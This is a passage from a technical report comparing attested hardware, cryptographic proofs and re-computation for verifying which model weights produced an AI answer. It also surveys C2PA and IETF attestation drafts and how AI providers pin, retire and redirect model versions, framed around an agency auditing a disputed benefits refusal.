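| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 16,384 | 44 | 135 MiB |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 1,024 | 110 | 19 MB |

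The systems ran on different chips and at different security levels, so the table shows only their rough scale and can't be used to rank them. Sable's speed and proof size are for a text of 4,096 tokens. Attestable, a company, has not named the proof system it uses or published a security analysis, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*.

Anthropic released FlashProve on 2 November 2026 with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the main measurements. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for any one token, which reduces the computation to be proved. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. Checking a proof takes 17 seconds on a 24-thread processor.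 The proofs hide the weights, and the team used the proof assistant Lean to prove the protocol correct.

Generating the proofs took the host 72 times as much graphics-chip time as processing the same text with vLLM, a widely used serving program, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

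*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) generated a proof for a 4,096-token text from a Qwen model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip, at a cost of 6.4 cents. The proof covers every token of the reply, where the reply stops, and the random draws. But it is not zero-knowledge, so it reveals some information about the weights. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak all of a closed model's weights, and therefore recommends the system for open-weight models.

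### Which model the proof is about

Sable and FlashProve both replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. A proof requires arithmetic with exactly one right result, and the floating-point arithmetic of ordinary serving software does not provide that. As a result, neither system proves anything about the model as hosts normally run it.

The replacement is a slightly different model. At 13.7% of positions in a standard text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B ranks a different token first from the 16-bit original. Solberg reports corresponding figures of 6.8% and 9.4% for FlashProve on two sets of text. If each token independently had a 6.8% chance of differing, fewer than one reply in 1,000 would match over 100 tokens. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that FlashProve's researchers scored 192 stored replies from ordinary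 serving software, and none matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. An honest host serving its model in the usual way would therefore have failed the strict check every time.

FlashProve has a looser check that accepts tokens other than the top choice, but its guarantee is weaker. Alternatively, the host can serve the whole-number version to customers, as Sable requires. The agency would then have to run its tests on that version too. The whole-number version need not be much worse than the original. For two Qwen3 models, Solberg found that it scored within 1.7 percentage points of the original on two common benchmarks.

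Text length is a more immediate obstacle for the agency. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words, and a disability claim with medical reports could easily be several times longer. Sable and Attestable could cover many claim files, but not very long ones.

### Proving a sample of the work

Some researchers save time by proving only part of the computation. Song proposes that the host commit to its weights as deployed, its hidden prompts, and its rules for choosing tokens. The host serves requests in ordinary floating-point arithmetic while recording intermediate results. Afterwards it commits to the record and proves that a random selection of steps is correct to within normal rounding error.

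If a fraction $\sigma$ of the work is bad, $k$ random checks all miss it with probability $(1-\sigma)^k$. In the default setting's borderline case, half the work is bad, so 105 checks would all miss it with probability $2^{-105}$. The probability needs to be this small because the host generates its own random selection by hashing, and it could keep altering its commitment until the selection missed the bad work. Even after $2^{64}$ attempts, its chance of success would be $2^{-41}$. Song applies 105 checks to each of three kinds of step, 315 in all.

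This works well against a host that substitutes a cheaper model, because then nearly every step is wrong. It is much weaker against tampering. With the default settings, a host could replace almost half the tokens in an answer and still might not be caught, yet changing "covers" to "does not cover" in a benefits assessment takes only two or three tokens. Stricter settings help, but lowering $\sigma$ to 0.1 raises the number of checks from 315 to 2,073. The system has also been slow so far. A proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds, at a lower security level than the default.

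*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) goes further in the same direction. The host commits to the activations, the numbers that pass between parts of the network as it computes an answer. The verifier starts from one number in the output, checks that it follows from the numbers feeding into it, picks one of those at random, and repeats the check until it reaches the input. It checks a whole path because a different model's numbers tend to look wrong only in the later layers, so a check at one random spot would often miss the substitution. Producing the proof takes the host milliseconds rather than minutes. However, the method is meant to catch only models that behave substantially differently, and the numbers shown to the verifier reveal something about the weights.

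### Re-computation

A verifier who has the weights can run the model again and compare the outputs. Rounding and random sampling usually make the two texts differ, so the verifier needs a measurement that stays nearly constant under such harmless variation but changes when the model does.

TOPLOC, by Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), uses the largest activations in the model's last layer, which change little from one machine to another. While generating an answer, the host takes the 128 largest activations once every 32 tokens and encodes their positions and values in the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes. The verifier later runs the request and the finished answer through the model and compares the resulting activations with the host's. This is much faster than generating the answer, because the verifier already has all the tokens and can process them together.

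Ong and colleagues reject an answer if more than 38 of the 128 values differ in their exponent, the part of a number that gives its rough size. They also set limits on smaller differences. Honest runs on different graphics chips and with different software had at most 28 exponent mismatches. Changing the system prompt, sometimes by only a few tokens, caused at least 67, and using a different model caused at least 125. TOPLOC had no false positives or false negatives in these tests. Producing the fingerprints took the host 0.26 milliseconds per token.

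Smaller changes to a model are harder to detect. Preliminary experiments found only a narrow margin between 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, and Ong and colleagues expect slight fine-tuning to be difficult to detect as well. A more basic weakness is that a host could write the answer with a cheaper model, run the finished text once through the proper model, and submit genuine fingerprints from that second step, which would show only that the proper model had read the text.

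Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, close this gap by checking the choice of tokens. Many serving programs choose a token by adding random noise to every candidate's score and taking the highest total. If the verifier has the seed, it can generate the same noise. Let $z_i$ be the verifier's score for token $i$, $g_i$ the noise and $T$ the temperature. The verifier finds its own preferred token $v$ and compares it with the host's token $h$:

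$$\delta = (z_v + T g_v) - (z_h + T g_h)$$

When the two tokens are the same, $\delta$ is zero, as it was for more than 98% of tokens when the host was honest. If the verifier's totals are 8.42 for "eligible" and 8.40 for "ineligible", and the host wrote "ineligible", then $\delta$ is 0.02 and rounding is a good explanation. A gap of 3 would suggest a different model or different settings. The verifier caps very large values of $\delta$ and averages over many tokens.

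In tests on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, 300 tokens were enough to tell 4-bit weights from 16-bit ones almost perfectly (an AUC above 0.999, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing). Subtler changes took more text to detect. Storing the model's working memory at 8 bits, for example, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When the honest runs came from a mixture of chips, the basic score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0 on the largest model.

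An assessment of 500 tokens is long enough to expose a 4-bit copy of the model, but a subtler change might show up only when the verifier combines several assessments. The result then applies to the group, not to any single assessment. A second method from Karvonen and colleagues compares compressed activations, as TOPLOC does, and separates 4-bit from 16-bit weights with two tokens. It sends 25% to 75% less data than earlier methods but, like TOPLOC, doesn't check how the host chose the tokens.

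Re-computation is used in practice where everyone involved has access to the weights. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model trained with the help of strangers' computers, which generated text in return for rewards to their owners. Validators used TOPLOC to check the text up to 100 times faster than it could be generated. They could also check random samples, because nobody knew in advance which batches they would pick. A customer of a service that hosts open-weight models can do something similar today by sending requests at temperature 0, which makes the seed unnecessary. However, a dishonest host could run the proper model only for those requests.

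For closed models, only someone the developer trusts with the weights can act as verifier. The developer could check the host's work and tell the agency the result, but this would be an independent check only if the host is a different company. The verifier also needs the full request, which in the agency's case includes the claimant's medical file.

### Costs and trust compared

| | Attested hardware | Cryptographic proof | Re-computation |
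|---|---|---|---|
| Whom or what the customer trusts | The chip maker, and the reviewed serving program | The mathematics and the verifying program | A verifier who holds the weights |
| Extra cost | Under 7% in speed | About 40 to 95 times the computing for each answer proved | Almost nothing for the host; one fast pass by the verifier |
| Works for closed models | Yes | Yes, if the proof is zero-knowledge | Only if the developer shares the weights or does the checking |
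| Main gap | Physical attacks | Usually covers a whole-number version of the model | Small changes in short texts |
| Use in 2026 | Commercial services | Mostly research prototypes | Networks that run open-weight models |

For an agency with a closed model and long case files, attested hardware is the only one of these techniques that looks practical at present. The proofs offer a stronger guarantee, and they would cost the agency less than the table suggests because it would not need to prove every answer. At Sable's price, proving the few hundred assessments that claimants dispute in a year would cost less than most of the appeals. The obstacles are FlashProve's short text limit and Sable's leakage.

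### The refusal of 3 March

None of the three techniques can start from the few records that the agency holds.

Attested hardware would help only if the host had used a protected server on 3 March and the agency had saved the attestation and signature with the assessment. In September the auditor could check both without the host's help, even if the host had since switched off the machine and deleted the weights. A hash matching the one from the agency's tests would show that X computed the assessment, since a fallback model would have a different hash. A protected server that the host installed in April could not attest to this assessment, because it could attest only to its own answers.

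A cryptographic proof allows more delay. The host can do the heavy computation in September, provided that it served the whole-number version of the model in March and still has the weights. But by the time it sends the answer, it must commit to the weights, the full request and the seed in a form the agency can keep. In *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026), a trusted registrar records a commitment to the weights and publishes an identifier for the model before the first request. Without an early commitment, a host could train a new model to reproduce the disputed text, commit to that model in September, and give a valid proof that this model produces it.

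The same goes for re-computation, where the evidence from March would be the seed or the fingerprints. With only the text, a verifier can still measure how probable each of its tokens is under X. But Karvonen and colleagues found that this method needs roughly five to ten times as much text to detect some changes, such as quantization, so one assessment would rarely provide enough. They also found that a host can defeat the method by adjusting the temperature.

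Re-computation also requires that somebody kept X. A 258-byte fingerprint can't be turned back into a model, and a verifier can only check it by running the same checkpoint and comparing the results. If the developer retired and deleted X in June, an auditor in September couldn't check fingerprints from March. Even if the developer kept a copy, the auditor would need a hash recorded in March to confirm that the copy had the right weights.

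## Why no standard has been accepted

Even if the host had run attested hardware on 3 March, the agency would have had no standard format for requesting the evidence and the auditor no standard procedure for checking it. A few published documents come close to filling this gap. The closest are guidance on AI models from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

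### Content Credentials

C2PA publishes Content Credentials, a format for signed records of a file's origin and edits. A credential contains statements about the file, a hash of the file, and a signature that covers both.

C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends the format to models. The developer lists the model's files and their hashes in a credential and signs it. Whoever runs the model can then sign a credential for each output and list the model as one of the output's "ingredients". C2PA has a separate label for model output that isn't media, so this isn't limited to pictures and video.

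Such a credential would give the agency a signed link from the text of 3 March to a particular set of files, which is far more than a model name. But the host decides which model to list, so it could answer with a cheaper model and list X, and every hash and signature would still be valid. C2PA suggests adding details of the environment where the model ran, but it gives no procedure for checking them. The hardware attestation it describes covers the machines that created the model.

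A newer C2PA mechanism requires even less of the signer. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) describes an "AI disclosure" that a signer can attach to an output. The type of model is the only mandatory field, so the model's name and identifier are optional. C2PA's examples use a web address as the identifier and include no hash of the weights. Signers can also record the prompt, random seed and other settings, so a credential could cover parts of the served configuration that a hash of the weights does not.

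Content Credentials are in wide use. C2PA (2026) counted more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications, and it describes the credentials' use mainly for photos, videos and other media. In *Authenticity of Information*, ISO, the international standards body, listed the format as a draft standard open for comment. ISO approval would not change what a credential proves about a model, because the credential would still carry the signer's statement.

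### A signature on every answer

The IETF draft is aimed squarely at the auditor's question. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a chain of signed records for the training data, the weights, any quantized copy, the deployment and finally each answer. Every record contains a hash of the one before it. For each answer, the host signs:

- a hash of the output and, if it chooses, a hash of the request;
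- the model's name and version;
- a hash of the deployed weights;
- the time, a sequence number and a value that is unique to the request.

The agency would get all this with the response and could store it with the assessment. But the provider holds the signing keys, so it could switch to a cheaper model and keep signing the old hash, even though Sharif lists silent substitution among the threats. The example deployment record has a field for a hardware attestation, which could reveal the switch if the attested program also measured the weights, but none of the nine steps Sharif sets out for a full audit checks that field. As written, the scheme records what the provider claimed and stops the provider from denying the claim later.

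It would also work poorly for an audit in September. Sharif recommends replacing the signing key for answers at least once a month and keeping the old key on a public list for another 30 days. The key used on 3 March would therefore be off the list by early May, and the auditor would have to ask the provider for it unless the agency had saved a copy.

Sharif's draft has little formal standing. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it expires after six months unless it is renewed. An IETF working group normally has to adopt a draft before it can become a standard. Sharif, of the London company CyberSecAI, was the only author, and the draft expired on 2 October 2026 with no evident successor.

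### Other drafts at the IETF

The draft *Cryptographically Verifiable Inference Chain for AI Agent Computational Provenance* (Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to requiring proof. Each log entry must contain a cryptographic proof or a hardware attestation that the claimed model computed the output. In the hardware version, the processor signs a statement that includes a hash derived from the request and the answer, which ties the statement to that one exchange. A mid-2026 list of drafts in the IETF's *Secure Patterns for Internet CrEdentials (spice)* shows a call to adopt another draft but not this one. The draft's expiry date was 19 September.

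*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) describes the most detailed design and its limits. In this design, a program inside protected hardware signs a receipt for a single answer. The paper sorts every item in the receipt by whether anyone else can check it. The model's name, its version and the time of the answer are only the program's assertions. A verifier can compare the model hash with a known value, but must also examine the attested program to learn whether the files with that hash ran.

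The receipts do not yet suit large models because they cover the main processor but not the graphics chip, where most of a large model's computation takes place. Tsyrulnikov describes the software as a demonstration. Its full check works only on Amazon's Nitro system, and the test there used a type of machine without a graphics chip. Tsyrulnikov submitted the draft, which is valid until 6 January 2027, as an informational document rather than a proposed standard. A disclosure filed with the IETF offers royalty-free licences for a pending patent application that may cover parts of the draft.

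Rotzin (2026), in *AFiR*, does without the special hardware. The operator signs each receipt with its own key, and Rotzin acknowledges that trust then depends on how the operator manages its keys. Rotzin reports that the system already handles live traffic. The draft's sample receipt names a Claude model and gives a hash of its weights, but the signer is an agent on Rotzin's own service, which would have no way to compute that hash. The sample is only an illustration, but a real receipt could contain the same unsupported claim and still pass the signature check.

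Among other proposals, Messous, Morand and Liu (2026), in *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents*, cover the identity of AI agents, and IETF's *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026) lists further receipt formats. Sokolov (2026), in *AEP over RATS*, asks the IETF's attestation group whether existing mechanisms already cover the pattern he describes. The question is reasonable because the IETF has already standardised a general attestation token and an architecture for public logs of signed statements. The group's agenda for 22 July listed no draft on AI models or inference (IETF, *RATS Agenda*, 2026). It did include the attestation of attached devices, which Tsyrulnikov suggests as a way to bring graphics chips into a receipt.

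So accepted or maturing standards exist for signing model files, for attesting machines and for making signed statements about an output, but no standard combines these to show which weights produced an answer. This conclusion is more certain for C2PA and the IETF than for ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, and the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI.

### The explanation as an argument

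One explanation for the gap has five premises:

1. Nobody has agreed on what counts as one model.
2. The standards for signing models stop at the file.
3. Proving what ran is expensive or needs special hardware.
4. Providers benefit from secrecy and from being free to change the model.
5. Buyers and laws ask for records, not proof.

If all five premises are true, a standard would be hard to write and costly to follow, the companies subject to it would not welcome it, and their customers would not miss it much. But some of the premises are weaker than others, and some explain less than they seem to.

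### What counts as one model

The drafts disagree about what to hash:

| Proposal | What the model hash covers |
|---|---|
| Sharif | The weights in a fixed order, or a combined hash built up layer by layer |
| Tsyrulnikov | One weights file, several files joined together, or a manifest that can include the tokenizer and configuration |
| Krishnan and colleagues | Weights alone in one passage, weights and architecture in another, and the inference configuration as well in a third |
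| Rotzin | Weights and architecture |

Two honest hosts could run the same checkpoint and publish different hashes. Similarly, C2PA allows a signer to describe a model with an adapter either as one fine-tuned model or as two models working together. It does not yet offer guidance on representing groups of models, which a service with a router or a fallback model would need.

Still, standards exist to settle such disagreements. Tsyrulnikov's receipt can include the name of the hashing method used, and a verifier must reject a method it doesn't recognise. A committee could similarly choose one method. The harder problem, which Tsyrulnikov acknowledges, is that a hash of the files doesn't capture changes the serving software makes as it loads them. A standard could require a separate record of those changes, so this problem too better explains why the work takes time than why nobody has finished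 it.

The premise about file standards is true but nearly circular. OpenSSF's signing scheme covers files at rest, and nothing in it prevents another standard from starting where it stops, as several of the drafts try to do. Its history is more useful as a clue about incentives. Companies such as Google and Microsoft contributed to that scheme, which protects their own models from tampering. A standard for proving what ran would let customers check up on the host, and none of the five IETF drafts with named authors and employers has an author from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Microsoft. (Oracle and Huawei, which also sell AI services, each employ at least one.)

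### Cost and hardware

Early in 2026, the computing power needed for proofs was a strong explanation for the lack of an accepted standard. In March, Krishnan and colleagues put the practical limit for cryptographic proofs at about 100 million parameters, with each proof taking minutes to hours. By November, FlashProve could handle a model with 400 billion parameters, although only for short texts and with many times the computing power of ordinary serving.

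Attested hardware, which is cheap to run and already on sale, weakens the premise further. Rotzin objects that most serverless cloud platforms, where customers don't control the machine, do not give applications access to these hardware features. This is an obstacle for a small company that rents such a platform, but much less of one for a large host that chooses its own machines.

A standard could also require proof for only some answers. Krishnan and colleagues would skip it for low-risk requests, ask for a hardware attestation when an agent makes financial decisions, and add a cryptographic proof in the most serious cases. With rules like these, an agency could pay for evidence on disability claims but not on routine letters. Cost can explain why providers do not prove every answer, but it is no longer a good explanation for the lack of a common format.

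### Secrecy and the freedom to change

Neither a hash nor a zero-knowledge proof reveals a model's weights, so protecting them is a poor reason to refuse a standard. Anthropic released FlashProve even though it keeps its weights closed.

If every answer carried the same kind of model hash, customers could tell when the provider introduced a new checkpoint, used a quantized copy or sent a request to a cheaper model. By sharing the hashes they received, they could work out how often the provider experiments on them. A provider might dislike this even if it had nothing dishonest to hide, since it updates and reroutes its service for ordinary reasons such as cost, speed and safety.

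Even this conflict has a technical remedy. Let $m$ be the hash of the model and $s$ a long random number that the host chooses afresh for each answer. The host signs

$$c = H(m \,\|\, s)$$

where $H$ is a hash function and $\|$ means joining the two values together. Because $s$ changes every time, customers cannot tell from $c$ whether two answers came from the same model. In a dispute, the host gives the auditor $m$ and $s$, and the auditor recomputes $c$. The host cannot switch to a different $m$ afterwards, because it would have to find another pair of values with the same hash. Tsyrulnikov suggests adding a secret value in this way to the hashes of requests and answers, for privacy. Inside attested hardware, the same method would let a provider keep its updates private from customers and still account for a single answer.

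No major provider appears to have pushed for such a scheme, which suggests that providers also value not having to account for individual answers. This is weak evidence, though, because they may have had more urgent things to do.

### What buyers and laws ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. Sharif presents the lifecycle draft as a way to meet this requirement, but the Act does not require cryptographic evidence that the logs are true. Similarly, some government guidance recommends AI bills of materials, but Sharif notes that the common formats describe a model's lineage without cryptographic verification.

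A signed receipt is a record, however, and a record is only useful if people can rely on it. A court or regulator could decide, without any change in the law, that an unsigned log under the provider's control is not good enough. Large customers have also shown some interest. The inference-chain draft lists employees of JPMorgan Chase and Telefónica among its authors, although an Internet-Draft doesn't commit those companies to anything.

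### Which premises carry the explanation

Weak demand and the provider's freedom to change the model probably explain most of the lack of a standard today. They reinforce each other, because a provider has little reason to accept a check that could expose it unless customers insist, and customers rarely insist on something no provider offers. The computation that proofs require explains much of the delay up to 2026, but it matters less with each new proof system. The lack of an agreed unit is mostly unfinished work, and the point about file standards restates the problem. This ranking is an inference, since the drafts document the technical gaps but contain no direct evidence of what providers or buyers want.

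Another possible reason, not covered by the five premises, is that the work is new. Standards bodies are slow, and Sharif's, Krishnan's and Rotzin's drafts all first appeared in 2026. If newness is the main reason, working groups should start adopting drafts like these over the next year or two, whereas if incentives are, small companies will keep submitting them and most will lapse. It is too early to tell which is the main reason, though Tsyrulnikov's draft has at least reached its third version. If a working group adopted a draft co-written by a large provider, that would be good evidence that the incentives had changed.

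### What a minimal standard would specify

A standard that could answer the auditor would need rules on five matters:

- **The identifier.** One method for turning a checkpoint into a hash, including the order of the files. The product name can appear beside the hash but cannot replace it.
- **Its coverage.** The weights in the form in which the software runs them, including any quantization or adapter, with separate hashes for the system prompt, filters and settings. If a request passes through several models, the record has to list all of them. Tsyrulnikov's receipt covers only one.
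- **The signer.** Either the provider, which makes the record a statement, or a key that exists only inside attested hardware, which can make it evidence of what ran. The record has to show which of the two it is, so that nobody mistakes a statement for proof.
- **The link to the output.** A signature over hashes of the exact request and the exact answer. The agency must then store both without changing a character. If the answer is only "approve" or "refuse", anyone could hash both words and see which one matches, so short answers need a secret random value in the hash.
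- **Retention.** The receipt, the attestation, the public keys and their certificates have to last as long as somebody can challenge the decision. An independent log should also record when each receipt arrived. Under Sharif's rules, verifiers must reject everything signed with a stolen key, so a theft in August would invalidate a receipt from March. A log entry from March would show that the receipt was older than the theft.

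Only the attested kind of signature needs special hardware, so a provider could follow the other rules now with an ordinary signing key. If the provider had done this, the agency would have had a precise statement, from 3 March onward, of which checkpoint assessed the claim. The statement might have been false, but the provider could not have revised it in September.

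## What providers guarantee about model versions

Without an accepted standard, the agency has to rely on the model name it saved on 3 March and on whatever the provider promised about that name. Providers' promises differ and often leave out parts of the served configuration. Some are also weak, such as Google's statement that its stable models "usually don't change". Between October and December 2026, Google began sending requests for several of these models to other models.

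### Fixed names and moving names

Anthropic makes the clearest promise. According to its *Model IDs and versioning*, each model ID refers to one fixed set of weights for as long as the ID exists, and an updated model gets a new ID. Older IDs end in a date, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. IDs since the 4.6 generation have no date, but a name like claude-sonnet-4-6 still refers to a fixed snapshot. Anthropic says it is a common misconception that these undated IDs are aliases that move to the best current version. The confusion is understandable because the undated name claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias. In late 2025 Anthropic said that it typically moved such aliases to a new snapshot within a week of release, and advised customers to use the dated name in production.

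OpenAI lists many models under both an undated name (gpt-5) and a dated snapshot (gpt-5-2025-08-07). In an API reference reproduced by Apidog, OpenAI recommends that customers pin a model version and run their own tests. It also tells them to expect different behaviour between snapshots, and classes this as a backwards-compatible change. That label makes sense to a programmer because the software still runs, but a benefits agency's refusal rate could jump after such a change.

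Some models have had no snapshot to pin. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user asked for a dated version of gpt-5-chat-latest so that later changes could not undermine published results. The user did not mind OpenAI keeping the system prompt secret as long as it stayed fixed.

Google divides its model names into stable, preview, latest and experimental. A "latest" name switches to each new release, which can be a preview. Google promises two weeks' notice by email only if the switch brings "breaking changes", a term it does not define there. If Google uses the term as OpenAI does, a model that recommends refusal more often would not count as a breaking change. In January 2026 gemini-flash-latest switched to a preview model, and in May to the stable gemini-3.5-flash.

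Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Bedrock host models that other companies developed. Azure customers run a model through a deployment, and Microsoft can upgrade some deployments itself. Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates* lists automatic upgrades of standard gpt-4o deployments starting on 9 March 2026, about three weeks before Microsoft was due to retire the model on Azure.

Amazon offers Claude in two ways. Claude Platform on AWS uses the same model IDs as Anthropic, according to AWS's *Available models*, and follows Anthropic's retirement dates. Bedrock uses its own ID format, and Amazon sets the retirement dates. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Choosing a model* documentation stated that models with the same snapshot date were identical on every platform. Bedrock customers received that assurance from Anthropic rather than from Amazon, which runs the service.

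### What a fixed version covers

Anthropic promises not to update the "weights or configuration" of an existing model ID, but says the infrastructure around the model can change, including the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic. It says an infrastructure update is the most likely cause of unexpected differences in a previously stable model. Anthropic doesn't specify whether numerical precision or hidden system prompts can change. "Configuration" might cover both, but customers can't be sure.

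Suppose the agency had tested and used a Claude model under one fixed ID. It could tell the auditor that, by Anthropic's account, the weights behind that ID on 3 March were the ones it had tested. But it could not say that the service behaved the same way as in the tests, because a new classifier or sampling rule might have changed the answers. The agency would also need to know that no fallback model had handled the claim.

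Google and OpenAI do not separate the weights from the rest of the service in this way. Google says that a stable name points to "a specific stable model" but doesn't say whether that includes filters or precision. OpenAI's advice to pin a version doesn't mention either. Both statements could cover the whole service, but it is safer to assume they cover only the model.

Customers have also lost control of some settings. The version of Anthropic's API dated 21 October 2026 rejects any request that sets the temperature, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Google deprecated the same setting in July 2026. An agency that used to set the temperature to 0 to reduce variation now has to accept the provider's choice on such services. Anthropic also reserves the right to change its sampling logic without changing the model ID.

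### Identifiers in the response

Some services return a code for the system behind the model along with the model's name. Microsoft describes one such field, system_fingerprint, in its Azure OpenAI reference and tells customers who set a seed to watch it for backend changes.

The agency could have compared the fingerprint on the assessment of 3 March with the one returned during its tests. A difference would show that the provider had reported a different configuration but, as the developer Schmalbach points out, not what had changed. The provider publishes no list of the components the fingerprint covers, so a new value could mean different weights or only a software update. The field can also be empty, depending on the provider and the model.

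A system fingerprint is much weaker than a hash of the weights, because the customer has nothing to recompute it from and must trust the provider to change it whenever something important changes. An unchanged fingerprint is also weak evidence that the filters stayed the same, since the response doesn't show whether the fingerprint covers them.

Anthropic returns a model name after a fallback. If the agency stores that name with the decision, it has a more specific record of this one kind of change.

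### Notice and retirement

Every provider eventually retires its models. Minimum notice periods range from two weeks to six months:

| Service | Minimum notice | What happens to requests afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants; previews may get only about two weeks | They fail |
| Anthropic | 60 days for public models | They fail |
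| Microsoft Azure | 60 days for generally available models, with no retirement in the first year | They fail, unless an automatic upgrade came first |
| Google's Gemini API | Two weeks for previews; no stated minimum for stable models | They fail or go to another model |

When Microsoft launches a model, it sets a "not sooner than" retirement date, which for generally available models is 365 days after launch. An agency can therefore plan before it has tested the model. Once OpenAI announces a shutdown date, it publishes the date in a form that software can read.

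OpenAI can shorten its six-month notice period for safety or compliance reasons. It also gave only three months' notice when it announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down several GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots on 14 January 2027. These appear to be ordinary, generally available models, and OpenAI does not explain the shorter period. GPT-5 got exactly six months' notice.

Notice of a model's retirement may not reach customers who use the model through another company. Anthropic emails customers who use a retiring model through its own API. It tells customers of cloud platforms to check the dates themselves, since Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages on Google Cloud follow separate schedules. One company can also have two schedules. In a forum post, *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a Google customer noted that one Google platform listed no shutdown date for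 that model while another listed 20 October 2026.

The notice periods are also short compared with an appeal. If the agency had used Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 March 2026, Anthropic would have announced the model's retirement on 14 April and withdrawn it on 15 June. By September the auditor could no longer send it a request. The weights, which re-computation would need, should still exist because Anthropic has committed to preserving them long term, but that commitment does not give an outside auditor access to them. OpenAI says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a model is shut down.

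These statements appear in documentation, which a provider can edit. Google Cloud's terms of service do include one deprecation policy, but Google says it applies only to listed features and services, such as editions of its programming assistant Code Assist. A customer who wants an enforceable promise about a model version should look for one in the contract.

### Google's redirected names

Google has redirected old model names, so the model that answers a customer's request can change while the request stays the same. Google announced most of the redirections below in its Gemini API changelog. The December ones appear in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces Google's later entries.

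| Name in the request | Released | Model that answers instead | Date of redirection | First notice in the changelog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 | 4 April 2025 | gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06 | 6 May 2025 | Same day |
| gemini-3-pro-preview | 18 November 2025 | gemini-3.1-pro-preview | 9 March 2026 | 11 days before |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 19 May 2026 | gemini-3.6-flash | 8 October 2026 | Same day |
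| gemini-3.7-flash | 13 August 2026 | gemini-3.8-flash | 8 October 2026 | Same day |
| gemini-2.5-pro | 17 June 2025 | gemini-3.8-flash | 1 December 2026 | 29 days before |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 17 June 2025 | gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 1 December 2026 | 29 days before |
| gemini-4-argon | 13 October 2026 | gemini-4-carbon | 15 December 2026 (planned) | 14 days before |

The first case is the oddest because the name contained a date. Google redirected the name again on 26 June 2025, this time to the stable gemini-2.5-pro, so someone who used it in April, May and July would have reached three different releases. Google announced the changes to developers, but 9to5Google (2025) reported that the consumer Gemini app showed no sign of the May update.

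The March 2026 redirection could have misled the agency's auditor. Google redirected the name gemini-3-pro-preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on 9 March. If the agency had assessed the claim with the original model on 3 March, an auditor who sent the file again under the same name in September would have been testing the newer model, and might have taken its answer as evidence about the original.

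Google had announced that it would "shut down" the older model. A June 2026 version of Google's *Gemini deprecations* defines a shut-down model as completely turned off, with its endpoint no longer available, so a reader would expect requests to fail. Yet in the changelog entry of 9 March, Google said both that it had shut the model down and that the old name now pointed to the new model. On Google Cloud, a separate platform, Google says customers can no longer access a model after its retirement date.

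A stable model name can also be short-lived. Google released gemini-3.7-flash on 13 August with an introductory price due to last until the end of the year. Eight weeks later, Google was sending requests for that model to another one. The changelog contained no earlier warning, although Google may have contacted customers directly. A government agency could easily take longer than eight weeks to test and approve a model.

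The December redirections moved requests for Gemini 2.5 models down a tier. On 18 September Google said that the models were not deprecated and that it would serve them "until further notice". It gave that notice on 2 November. Requests for gemini-2.5-pro now go to 3.8 Flash, from Google's faster and cheaper range, although in June Google had recommended another Pro model as the replacement. Requests for gemini-2.5-flash now go to a Flash-Lite model. A newer model from a cheaper range can still be better than an older one, but an agency's tests of 2.5 Pro don't show how 3.8 Flash treats disability claims.

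A customer who missed the announcements could still have noticed a change in the bill, because Google charges for redirected requests at the new model's rates. TecAdmin's *Gemini 2.5 Pro & Flash Shutdown on 1 Dec 2026* (2026) also warns that some requests may fail because the newer models reject older settings. But a bill is a poor substitute for a model name on each answer, and Google's redirection notices do not specify which name the response will contain.

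All the redirections in the table were deliberate, and Google announced each one publicly, so they were silent only for customers who missed the announcement. Google redirects requests so that existing software keeps working, a benefit it stresses in its notice about Gemini 4 Argon. For a shopping assistant, a slightly different model is probably better than an error message. The agency would be better off with the error, because claims would wait while staff tested a replacement instead of going through a model that nobody at the agency had approved.

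### Filters and faults

Two events at Anthropic, both described earlier, involved parts of the service that a fixed model ID doesn't cover. The first, the hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5, was deliberate, but customers couldn't see when the safeguards affected a particular answer. Anthropic replaced them with routing that it announces and that customers can see in the response. The weights behind the Fable 5 ID need not have changed, so Anthropic could have kept its promise about model versions throughout.

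The other, the routing fault of August 2025, was an accident. Outsiders know about it in detail because Anthropic later published a postmortem. The postmortem is useful to an auditor investigating August 2025 as a whole, but less useful for a single decision, because the published figures do not identify which requests the fault affected.

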